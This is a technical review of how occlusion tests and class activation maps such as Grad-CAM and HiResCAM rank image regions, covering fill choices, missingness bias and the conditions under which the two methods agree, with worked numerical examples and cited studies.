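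The fill used to cover part of an image can leave too much of the original behind. Petsiuk and colleagues found blurring unsuitable for removing small regions, because a good classifier can usually recover the missing detail from the surroundings and from what the blur leaves. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring the segments of an image. Giving each segment its own average colour hid less from the classifier than painting all the segments one colour, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller and more uniform.

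Occlusion can also fail in the opposite way, by introducing evidence of something else. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and tracked the predictions of a ResNet-50. As they covered more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of each image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. They changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first, which suggests that the black squares themselves caused much of the change. The researchers call this effect missingness bias.

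They then measured how the bias affects explanations from LIME, a method that masks many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. They made LIME maps for the same ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed little more than random maps would.

This is strong evidence against LIME with a constant fill on that network, but weaker evidence against the sliding patch. LIME covers a large part of the image in every run, whereas a single 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image. An image with one grey square looks much less like a crossword puzzle than an image with a hundred black ones. But the effects measured with a sliding patch are often small, so even a slight reaction to the patch's edge may reorder regions with similar effects.

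Jain and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to use a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares and processes each as a separate unit, or token. It can run with some tokens left out, so it needs no fill. When tokens were left out, its predictions stayed stable or changed to related classes. Convolutional networks cannot leave out squares, but retraining one with half of the squares randomly blacked out greatly reduced the problem. However, a map of the retrained network's behaviour does not necessarily explain the predictions of the network already in use.

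*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a way to correct occlusion without changing the network, tested with a 50-pixel patch and a stride of 3. In a photograph with several unicycles, the corrected map marked all of them, while the ordinary map marked only one. People also rated the corrected maps as better and more satisfying explanations. Those ratings are weak evidence that the maps show what the network used, since it may have depended on only one unicycle.

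### Measuring whether a fill is safe

The work on missingness bias left open how to tell a good fill from a bad one without retraining anything. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose a score for this called R-OMS (reference out-of-model-scope). They cover randomly chosen segments of an image, a few more at each step until the whole image is covered, and average the probability of the originally predicted class across the steps. A higher score means that the fill disrupts the network's predictions less, so the network can still use what remains of the image.

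One study compared five ways to fill the hidden parts of an image: the average colour of the dataset, patches from random training images, a colour drawn from the image itself, a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels inwards, and a diffusion model, which generates plausible image content for the gap. It also varied the number and shape of the segments, and the network. The choice of fill affected the score most.

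| Setting | Variation in R-OMS score |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of segments | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of segments | 0.037 |

Patches from other photographs gave low scores, even though their pixels are natural, because they add content that contradicts the rest of the image. Plain colour fills were safer with a few large segments, while the two inpainting methods were safer with many small ones.

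Missingness bias depends on the trained network as well as the fill, so it can't be judged by looking at the images alone. When Blücher and colleagues covered segments with the average colour, a standard ResNet-50 soon stopped predicting the original class. Another ResNet-50, trained with a more elaborate procedure, confidently predicted the correct class even for heavily covered images. The result from Jain and colleagues therefore applies to the ResNet-50 they tested, and the same black squares may have little effect on another one.

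The diffusion model had the highest scores throughout, but a fill can also score well by restoring what was covered. A fill that restored the original pixels would get the best score, because the prediction would never change, and it would be useless for an occlusion test. A diffusion model that sees half a dog may well paint the other half, which would raise its score. On a vision transformer, however, Blücher and colleagues found that covering segments with the diffusion model gave scores and internal activations similar to those from dropping the tokens. Dropping a token cannot repaint anything, so the agreement suggests that repainting was not the main reason for the high scores, at least on that network.

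These scores describe how reliable covered images are and do not rank regions. But Blücher and colleagues showed that the choice of occlusion settings can change the conclusions people draw. They ran deletion tests, which remove regions in the order a map ranks them, with 40 combinations of fill, number of segments and network. The same explanation methods ranked in 17 different orders when the most important regions were removed first, and in 23 when the least important were removed first.

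### Floods in radar images

Schlegel and Hänsch examined occlusion maps for a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, which they trained to separate water from background in satellite radar images. They used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from Sen1Floods11, a public dataset of floods around the world. They covered parts of each image with square patches 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, or with superpixels, which are irregular segments that follow the outlines in the image. For each patch, they averaged the fall in the probability of water over the area the network had labelled as water, excluding the pixels under the patch. A high value for a piece of land therefore means that covering it weakened the detection of water elsewhere.

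Larger patches had larger effects, as expected, since the largest covers a sixteenth of the image. They also combined the effects of different features. A 128-pixel square over a narrow river contains far more land than water, and its single value cannot show which of the two caused the effect. A superpixel that follows the river gave a different value for the same stretch of water. Small patches and superpixels produced maps that followed the image more closely, but small patches are slow. Without overlap, a 512-pixel image needs 16 runs with the largest patch and 4,096 with the smallest.

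The five fills produced three distinct kinds of map:

| Fill | What the map tended to highlight |
|---|---|
| Minimum value of the radar channel | Land more than water, in all types of scene |
| Average background value | Depended on the scene; sometimes water, sometimes land |
| One value drawn from the surrounding pixels | Much the same as the average background value |
| A patch from another image | Much the same as the average background value |
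| The region's own pixels, shuffled | Boundaries between water and land |

Black is a common default for covering patches of ordinary photographs, and its radar counterpart is the minimum value. Water usually returns a weak echo and looks dark in a radar image, so a patch filled with the minimum value resembles water. Covering land with this patch makes the land look like water, whereas covering water leaves it dark and removes only its natural variation. Schlegel and Hänsch think this explains why land received higher occlusion values almost everywhere, whatever it contained.

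In images with wide rivers and large stretches of water, using the average background value gave water positive values and land negative ones, while using the minimum value ranked land above water. Anyone who had computed only one of the two maps would have concluded that the network relied mainly on water or mainly on land, depending on which map it was.

Schlegel and Hänsch then used a deletion test to see which maps were faithful. They removed regions in the order each map ranked them, replacing water with average background and background with average water. After each removal, they measured how well the predicted water still matched the hand-drawn labels, using a Dice score where 1 is a perfect match. In the wide-river scenes, following the background fill's ranking lowered the score to about 0.3 after 30% of the regions were removed. With the minimum fill's ranking, the score stayed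 near 0.8 at first and dropped sharply only after about 70%. In scenes with tiny spots of water, the background fill did even better, and the score collapsed within the first 10%. But in the other three types of scene, the background fill also ranked land above water and did little better than the minimum fill.

They conclude that no fill was the most faithful overall and that maps that ranked water first matched the network's behaviour better. The first conclusion is safe, but the second depends partly on how they built the test, which counts predictions only inside the area that the network had labelled as water. Removing water damages that area directly, whereas removing land can affect it only from outside. The test also replaced water with the average background, which is nearly the same replacement that the background fill made when they computed the map. Blücher and colleagues found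 that explanations score best when the map and the deletion test use the same fill, so the background fill may have had an advantage.

Schlegel and Hänsch warn about the shuffled pixels. In scenes with small or narrow bodies of water, the score fell early for this fill too, which would normally count in favour of the map. They suspect this is a coincidence. Shuffling a patch that contains a thin river mixes water with land and destroys the boundary, so the map marks the river because of the broken boundary, and it does well on the deletion test because the area it marked is water.

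### Single regions or combinations

Schlegel and Hänsch always covered one region at a time. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, also varied the number of regions covered at once. They built more than 300 versions of the occlusion procedure from interchangeable parts and ran them on 1,000 photographs with AlexNet, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, which took close to a billion forward passes. Every version filled the covered segments with an average colour that faded out towards the segment's edge. To score a map, they removed pixels in two runs, one starting with the least important and the other with the most important. The score is the difference between the average class probabilities in the two runs, which is about 0 for a random map.

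| What each run covers | Number of runs | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One segment | up to 50 | 13.3 |
| All segments but one | up to 50 | 14.9 |
| Random combinations | 400 | 22.3–24.1 |
| Random combinations | 4,000 or 8,000 | 24.0–25.8 |

The ranges in the table include results from four formulas for turning outputs into values, including those of RISE and LIME. The choice of formula made little difference here, although most papers on new methods emphasise it. It made no difference when each run covered a single segment, because all the formulas then rank the segments in the same order. Maps scored higher when their segments followed the outlines in the image than when the segments were squares. They also scored higher when they blended the values of neighbouring segments smoothly from pixel to pixel.

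The ordinary sliding patch belongs in the first row, so by this measure it gives the worst ranking of the four. But the measure favors methods that test combinations of regions, because it removes regions cumulatively and most of the images it uses have many regions missing. A sliding patch measures the effect of one region while everything else stays in place. Someone who wants to know that effect can still use the method despite its low score, but the score is a good reason not to read the map as a list of regions to remove one after another, especially where regions can substitute for each other.

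Blücher and colleagues found the shape of segments to be the least influential setting, whereas Pihlgren and Främling count segmentation among the most influential. The two results are compatible because the first concerns whether the network still recognises a covered image, and the second concerns how well the finished map orders the pixels. Segments that match object outlines can improve the order without making the covered images more natural. Pihlgren and Främling also used only one fill colour, so their comparison cannot show whether segmentation matters more than the choice of fill.

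### When two fills give two rankings

Suppose a dark fill ranks region A above region B and a blur ranks B above A. The measured effect depends on both the region and its replacement, so neither ranking is simply the order of importance. A single occlusion map therefore cannot serve as the standard for judging a class activation map, since a different fill might have made the two agree. If the network is prone to missingness bias, the effect may reflect the replacement patch more than the region. The conflicting rankings do not show that either test went wrong, because each effect is the exact difference between two outputs of the network.

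A defender of occlusion can argue from that exactness that each fill correctly measures the effect of a different change. In the flood images, the minimum value shows what happens to the detection of water when a piece of land turns as dark as water, and the average background shows what happens when it turns into ordinary land. Someone who knows which change matters in practice can choose the fill to match. Sarpong and Commey similarly want authors to report a method's assumptions with the map. They also note that replacing features independently of the rest of the input is equivalent to replacing them with values that fit the rest only if the features are independent of one another. Neighbouring pixels are never independent, so we should expect some disagreement between fills.

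The claim that one of these fills shows the effect of the region's absence is harder to defend. Absence has a fairly clear meaning for a vision transformer, which can drop the region's tokens, but a convolutional network has no such operation, so the case for any particular fill has to rest on indirect evidence such as the R-OMS score.

Trying several fills and trusting the regions that rank high under all of them helps only if the fills insert different kinds of content. Three of the five fills in the flood study gave similar maps, but this was not independent confirmation, because the three fills in effect repeated one test. Most of the pixels in the dataset were background, so values drawn from nearby and patches drawn from other images were usually background too.

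## The conditions under which the two rankings must coincide

A class activation map and an occlusion test rank regions identically if the class score is a sum of contributions from the regions and covering a region removes only that region's contribution. Networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer meet the first condition at their last convolutional layer. Whether they meet the second depends on how they respond to the patch covering the region.

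### Why the methods agree in the simplest case

Number the grid positions from 1 to Z, and let M(i) be the value of the class activation map at position i, before ReLU and scaling. With average pooling and one linear layer, the class score is

S = (1/Z) Σᵢ M(i) + b

where b is the bias. Suppose that covering region i sets every channel's activation at position i to zero and leaves all other activations unchanged. M(i) becomes zero, so the new score is S − M(i)/Z. The occlusion effect is the old score minus the new one:

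E(i) = M(i)/Z

The bias cancels because both scores include it. Since Z is the same for every region, E and M rank the regions in the same order.

The strip of four pixels with brightness 1, 2, 7 and 4 meets these conditions if its filters move two pixels at a time. The first position then depends only on pixels 1 and 2, and the second only on pixels 3 and 4. The map for "ridge" is 1 and 3, and the score is 2. Blacking out the first pair of pixels lowers the score to 1.5, and blacking out the second pair lowers it to 0.5. The effects, 0.5 and 1.5, are the map values divided by two, so the two rankings match. When the filters move one pixel at a time, as in the original example, the map is 1, 5 and 3, but blacking out the pixels under each position has effects of −0.33, 1.33 and 2. The top two positions swap places because each patch also alters a neighbouring position.

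The fill can produce nonzero activations, as long as they are the same wherever it goes. Every covered position then has the same map value v, and the effect is (M(i) − v)/Z. All the effects shift by the same amount, which preserves their order but can change their signs. With v = 2, the two-position strip has effects of −0.5 and 0.5. The first region now looks like evidence against "ridge", although it added 0.5 to the score.

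Contribution, necessity and sufficiency also give the same ranking in this case, because M(i)/Z measures all three. It is the amount the region contributes to the score, the amount the score falls without the region and, apart from the bias, the score from that region alone. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) connects CAM to the Shapley value, a game theory measure that averages the effect of adding a region over every possible order of adding the regions. For these networks, the original CAM values are the Shapley values of the positions, up to a constant factor.

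*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves a similar result for four gradient-based methods. They give the same values as replacing single features with zeros if the network is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A very shallow network trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews came close to this, with each word contributing almost independently of its context.

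Those methods multiply the gradient by the input or otherwise combine the two, and the same paper shows why the gradient alone is not enough. Suppose one investment of $100,000 grows 1.05-fold and another of $1,000 grows tenfold. The second has the larger gradient, 10 against 1.05, but the first contributes far more to the final capital, $105,000 against $10,000. Class activation methods likewise multiply weights by activations, so their values can match the effect of removing a feature.

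Even on a linear model, Grad-CAM's ranking is only guaranteed to match the occlusion ranking if each channel has one weight that is valid at every position. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) proves that, on a linear model, all the attribution methods it covers are equivalent except Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, another gradient method. On the strip with a separate weight for every activation, Grad-CAM ranks the middle position first, although setting that position to zero lowers the score least.

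### What the derivation assumes

The derivation uses seven conditions:

| Condition | What can happen if it fails | Section |
|---|---|---|
| One channel weight is valid at every position | Grad-CAM highlights a position that adds nothing | Why class activation maps can highlight regions that do not affect the score |
| Covering a region changes only its own position | The effect includes changes elsewhere on the grid | Why class activation maps can highlight regions that do not affect the score |
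| Regions do not interact after the feature maps | The effect of a region depends on what else is visible | Why occlusion can give little credit to evidence the network uses |
| The fill is neutral | The effect includes a reaction to the patch | How occlusion tests are computed, and how their settings change the ranking |
| Both methods explain the same output | One ranking concerns the score, the other the probability | Below |
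| Both methods use the same resolution | Enlarging the map blends neighbouring values | How class activation maps are computed |
| Both methods keep negative values | Evidence against the class looks like no evidence | Below |

If all these conditions hold, the two rankings are identical, so different rankings mean that at least one condition has failed. The rankings can also match when some conditions fail. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM map for a cat in one photograph was very similar to the occlusion map, even though they used a VGG network, whose fully connected layers mean that agreement isn't guaranteed. Small violations don't change the order when the regions' values are far apart.

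### Class score against class probability

The two methods, as originally described, use different outputs. Selvaraju and colleagues take gradients of the class score, whereas Zeiler and Fergus plot the class probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attribution methods in general lack a clear distinction between scores and probabilities.

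Suppose a network has two classes and meets all the other conditions. Region A adds 2 to the scores of both classes, while region B adds 1 to the score of class 1 only.

| | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 2 | 0.731 |
| Without A | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| Without B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The class activation map for class 1 ranks A first, by 2 to 1. Occlusion on the class score gives the same ranking, with effects of 2 and 1. Occlusion on the class probability ranks B first, because covering B lowers the probability by 0.231 and covering A does not change it. Both rankings are correct, because A supplies most of the class 1 score, while class 1 beats class 2 only because of B.

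Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour the probability. They show that if a feature has the same gradient for every class score, however large, its gradient for every probability is zero. They also point out that softmax depends only on differences between scores, so two networks can make identical predictions and have very different score maps. In a second network, region A might add nothing to either class. The scores would be 1 and 0, the probability of class 1 would still be 0.731, and the score map would rank B first. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it would be the same for both networks. This is a serious objection to reading a score map as an explanation of why the network chose one class over another, although the argument does not show how often trained networks differ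 in this way.

Grad-CAM can explain the probability too. Cai proves that its map for the probability of class c, before ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between score maps. Up to a constant factor,

P(i) = p_c × Σₖ pₖ × (M_c(i) − Mₖ(i))

where p_c and pₖ are class probabilities and the sum runs over all the other classes k. In the example, A gets 0.731 × 0.269 × (2 − 2) = 0 and B gets 0.731 × 0.269 × (1 − 0) = 0.197. The map now ranks B first, as occlusion on the probability does. With only two classes, the two methods always agree on the order if the other conditions hold. Covering a region reduces the lead of class 1 over class 2 by exactly the difference between the region's contributions to the two scores, and the probability depends only on that lead.

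The subtraction also explains the maps for one of Cai's photographs, which contains a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The score map for "tiger cat" highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not. In a network that ends in average pooling, a positive value at the last layer means that the position raised the score for "tiger cat". The score map, which Cai counts as wrong, is therefore wrong only as an explanation of why "tiger cat" scored higher than the other classes.

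Probability maps fail when the network is nearly certain, because every pₖ in the formula is then close to zero. For one image, a ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the score map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. Occlusion on the probability would have a similar problem, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a probability to 1. Covering a region then has no measurable effect unless it removes about half of the class's lead in score. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas make an exception for Grad-CAM, which they say may do better with scores.

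Cai explains the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the class probability. This prevents the map from vanishing but does not settle the disagreement in the example, where A would get 2 and B about 1.27. For two rival classes, it is simpler to use the difference between their scores as the output of both methods. That difference is still a sum over positions, so the derivation applies to it, and it does not vanish when the network is certain. In the example, it ranks B first, with 1 for B and 0 for A.

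### Evidence that similar classes share

With three or more classes, the two methods can disagree even when both use the probability. Suppose that in a photograph of a tiger shark, the body adds 5 to the scores of "tiger shark" and "great white shark", and the stripes add 1 to the scores of "tiger shark" and "zebra". "Zebra" also has a bias of 2.

| | Tiger shark | Great white shark | Zebra | Probability of tiger shark |
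|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.705 |
| Without the stripes | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.488 |
| Without the body | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.114 |

Occlusion on the probability ranks the body first, but the probability version of Grad-CAM ranks the stripes first, by 0.183 to 0.124. The gradient describes small changes, for which great white shark is the main competing class. Removing the whole body is a large change, after which zebra becomes the most probable class. Softmax therefore makes features interact after the feature maps, even in a network whose class scores are plain sums.

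The stripes distinguish the two sharks from each other, and the body distinguishes both from the zebra. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) proposes a class activation method for finding features that, like the stripes, distinguish similar classes. The method averages the score gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class. It then removes the part of the target's score gradient that points in the same direction as this average, and multiplies the remainder by the activations. If the body and the stripes activated separate channels, and the great white shark were the only comparison class, CASE would keep the stripes and give the body a value of zero.

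Williamson and colleagues first tested whether the maps for a network's two most probable classes highlight different pixels. For each network and dataset, they drew 1,000 images at random, kept those the network classified correctly, and compared the top 5% of pixels in the two maps. On ImageNet photographs, the typical overlap for CASE was significantly below half on all four networks. For Grad-CAM, they found no evidence that it was below half on ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. The strongest evidence for rival classes therefore often lies in the same pixels in real photographs, as in region A of the two-class example.

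The fourth network, DenseNet-201, gave different results at different layers. At its last convolution, the overlap was significantly below half for every method. At the final normalisation layer, just before the pooling, it was significantly below half only for CASE and Score-CAM. Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to the last convolution having few but selective active channels. However, that convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the pooling, so a map computed there omits most of what makes up the class score. The derivation applies to the layer before the pooling.

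Their second test removed the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. CASE did about as well as the other methods on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201. On VGG-19, the average fall was 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for Score-CAM, and 0.154 for LayerCAM, a variant that weights each position by its own positive gradients. Williamson and colleagues conclude that the regions that best distinguish a class are not always those whose removal lowers confidence most.

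The shark example can explain this result, but the two-class example cannot, because with two classes the distinguishing region is also the one whose removal lowers the probability most. In the shark example, covering the body lowers the tiger shark's probability more than covering the stripes does, even though the body doesn't help distinguish it from the closest competing class. A network with 1,000 classes has many more distant classes whose probabilities could rise when a region is covered. The layers after VGG-19's feature maps may also have contributed, since they allow regions to interact.

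### Evidence against a class

The choice of output can also change whether a region counts for or against a class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, Zintgraf and colleagues found that the bird's face supported GoogLeNet's prediction of "cockatoo", while parts of its body counted against it. They think the body probably supported the network's second most likely class, "white wolf". The body could have raised the cockatoo score and still lowered the cockatoo probability if it raised the wolf score by more.

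A region can also lower the class score itself, and then ReLU hides what occlusion reveals. Suppose three regions contribute 4, −3 and 0 to a class score of 1:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM after ReLU, before scaling | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion effect on the score | 4 | −3 | 0 |

Covering region 2 raises the score from 1 to 4, so occlusion ranks it last, or second if the ranking uses absolute size. The finished Grad-CAM map ties it with region 3 because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Omitting ReLU restores the agreement here. Cai regards the map before ReLU as the original explanation because some areas may count against the prediction, as region 2 does here.

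Omitting ReLU makes no difference if the map has no negative values. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) describes a network that gives each class its own group of feature maps and averages the group to get a raw class score. The activations and weights are never negative, so the Grad-CAM map isn't either. Yet for a photograph of a shipping crate with a rubbish bin nearby, the occlusion and RISE maps contained negative regions.

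One possible source of disagreement is the network's last step, which divides each class's raw score by the total for all classes. If "crate" has a raw score of 6 and "bin" has 4, the output for "crate" is 0.6. Covering the bin could remove the 4 and raise that output to 1 without changing the raw score for "crate". An occlusion test on the final output would give the bin an effect of −0.4, while the map for "crate" would give it zero. Farvardin and Chapman suggest using positive evidence for other classes as negative evidence for the target, which would make the bin appear in the map.

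In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, removing a small share of the pixels that the occlusion and RISE maps marked as irrelevant could raise the network's accuracy. The Grad-CAM maps produced no such gain, and Farvardin and Chapman suspect this is because those maps have no negative values.

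## Why class activation maps can highlight regions that do not affect the score

A class activation map can give a high value to a region whose removal would leave the class score unchanged. This can happen because the method multiplies a whole feature map by one weight, although the later layers may use only some positions in that map. It can also happen when the weights are right, because a feature at one position in the map may respond to pixels elsewhere in the image.

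*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives an example from a network that classifies defects on silicon wafers. One wafer had a cluster of defects at its centre. Its occlusion map marked the centre, but its Grad-CAM map was brightest in the lower-left corner. Either mechanism could have produced the bright corner, and the two maps alone do not show which one did.

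### One weight for a whole feature map

The smallest example has one channel and two positions, with activations of 1 and 3. The final layer multiplies the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, so the class score is 1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Weight in the final layer | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in score when the activation becomes zero | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 1.5 |
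| HiResCAM | 1 | 0 |

For example, a feature map might have activations of 1 at position 1 and 3 at position 2, which the network weights by 1 and 0 to give a score of 1. The gradients equal these weights. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5, which gives position 1 a value of 0.5 and position 2 a value of 1.5. Position 2 therefore appears three times as important as position 1, even though the network ignores it, and the values add up to 2, twice the actual score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, giving 1 and 0, which exactly match the falls in score when each position is set to zero.

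Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, put a bound on this error. They arrange the gradients in a matrix G, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces G with a matrix W in which every column is flat. If the activations change by a small amount ΔA, the change in score that W implies differs from the one that G implies by at most

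‖G − W‖ × ‖ΔA‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, G is (1, 0) and W is (0.5, 0.5), so ‖G − W‖ is about 0.71. Setting position 2 to zero changes the activations by 3, which allows an error of up to 2.1. The actual error is 1.5, because Grad-CAM implies a fall of 1.5 and the score does not fall at all. HiResCAM uses G itself, so its error is zero. The bound concerns small changes, unless the layers after the feature maps are linear, as they are here.

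Averaging the gradient should do the most harm when the evidence occupies a small part of the image, since it spreads the gradient from that part over the background. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared eight existing methods on brain scans in which the tumours covered a few percent of the image, and HiResCAM located the tumours best. This result fits this argument, but a tumour's outline doesn't show which pixels the network used.

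Draelos and Carin measured the error more directly, on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling and computed the distance between each map and the true contributions of the positions. On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance is always zero in such networks, but Grad-CAM's was above zero for every class, even with ordinary trained weights. The distances do not measure how often the order of the regions changed.

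Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of maps, and usually judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map bigger 14% of the time. Potted plants were an exception, with 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% compared with 29.1% on the ResNet variant). The less accurate maps therefore looked more convincing. A map that neatly covers an object is weak evidence that the network used the whole object.

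In medical images, this error can cause Grad-CAM to highlight the wrong organ. For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Researchers usually cannot know in advance which regions do not affect a network's output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore built networks that cannot use part of the image, so any highlight in that part is an error.

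One theorem about Grad-CAM concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the highest activation in each small block) and one linear layer. The filters and weights are random, except that the linear layer has zero weights for the lower half of the pooled activations. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least a positive constant times the overall brightness of the image patch underneath. The constant is the same in both halves. On average, Grad-CAM therefore highlights every part of the image that isn't black, including the lower half, which the network cannot use.

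The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the values at each position average zero until Grad-CAM's ReLU removes the negative ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name the focus on untrained networks as the main limitation. They also assume a single linear layer, which they defend as the dominant design since ResNet. But the theorem does not cover networks that, like ResNet, average each channel before that layer, because they have no separate weights for the lower half to set to zero.

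The experiment with a trained network is more persuasive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 rows, and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The top five rows still respond to pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the score. After training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those weights left intact.

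They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class at the bottom. They made STACK-MIX by joining slices of two photographs, and STACK-GEN by using an image generator to draw one animal on top of another. The table gives the norm of the map (again the square root of the sum of squares) in the unseen strip as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

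| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A map with the same value everywhere would score 49, the square root of the strip's share of the area. Grad-CAM's maps therefore favoured the visible part but still gave the unseen animal substantial values. An occlusion test would give zero for any area inside the strip, because covering it does not change the class score, whatever the fill.

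Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did little better than Grad-CAM because they also give each channel a single weight. A channel that responds to the animal's fur gets a high weight because the network uses it in the upper rows, and the same weight also multiplies the channel's response to fur in the lower rows.

Another reason for Eigen-CAM's result is that the method maps the main pattern in the activations without using any information about the class or the later layers, so it cannot reflect which rows those layers use. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps made from activations alone barely change when the final classifier's weights are replaced with random ones.

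### A duplicate that the score ignores

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) included occlusion in a similar test in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of a trained network. Each photograph had its own copy of the final layers, so the score for the top-left photograph's class depended on that photograph alone. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class, and the other two showed different classes. Rao and colleagues call this arrangement DiFull because it fully disconnects the photographs.

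They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and produced 2,000 maps with each method. The localisation score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1, a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and a map that divides its values equally between the two photographs of the same class scores 0.5.

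Grad-CAM's maps concentrated on both the top-left and bottom-right photographs, although only the top-left one could affect the class score. Occlusion's localization score was close to 1 because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the class score. The only values outside the top-left photograph came from patches that overlapped its border.

Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging gradients across positions. Suppose the input is a grid of four photographs, and the final layers average each channel over only the top-left one and then apply a linear layer. The gradient of a channel is then some number g at each position in that photograph and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the whole grid, so it weights the channel by g/4 everywhere. Apart from a constant factor, it would use the same weight if all four photographs were connected to the score. If the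 bottom-right photograph were an exact copy of the top-left one, both would receive identical values and the localisation score could not exceed 0.5. HiResCAM avoids this problem by multiplying each activation by its own gradient, and Rao and colleagues found near-perfect localisation for that calculation.

RISE, which covers many random regions at once, did poorly on DiFull even though it also works by changing the input. It credits a disconnected pixel whenever that pixel is visible together with important parts of the top-left photograph, and these coincidences did not average out over 1,000 masks. The sliding patch does better because it changes one place at a time.

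Rao and colleagues also ran an ordinary version of the test, in which a single network processes the whole grid. When two photographs showed different breeds of dog, the occlusion map for one breed also highlighted the other dog. That highlight may be correct, because the breeds share features that the network can use in either photograph. DiFull removes this ambiguity and can identify highlights on the wrong photograph, but it cannot show whether a map correctly ranks the regions within the right one.

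### Comparing the methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains less of the network than occlusion does. It starts from the last feature maps and describes only how the final layers turn them into a score, whereas occlusion changes the pixels, so its effects pass through every layer. Rao and colleagues consider Grad-CAM's task much easier, and they compared the methods again with both applied to the same layer. For occlusion at the last convolutional layer, they covered 5 by 5 blocks of positions in the feature maps instead of squares of pixels.

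At that layer, Grad-CAM, occlusion and two gradient-based methods localised about equally well in the ordinary grid test, where every photograph had a different class. They also tended to score high or low on the same images. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the input instead, it highlighted edges in all four photographs, and its median localisation score was below that of a map spread evenly over the grid. Grad-CAM's usual success in finding objects therefore depends heavily on the last feature maps, whose channels already respond to whole objects or large parts of them.

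Some of the remaining difference was a matter of resolution. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and it gives every pixel its own value. Rao and colleagues compared its localisation scores at the input with those of Grad-CAM at the last layer:

| Network | Rank correlation, original pixel maps | Rank correlation, blurred pixel maps |
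|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

These correlations measure whether the two methods did well on the same images, not whether they ranked the regions within an image in the same order. Still, blurring a map adds no information about the network, so much of the apparent disagreement on VGG-19 came from pixel-level noise.

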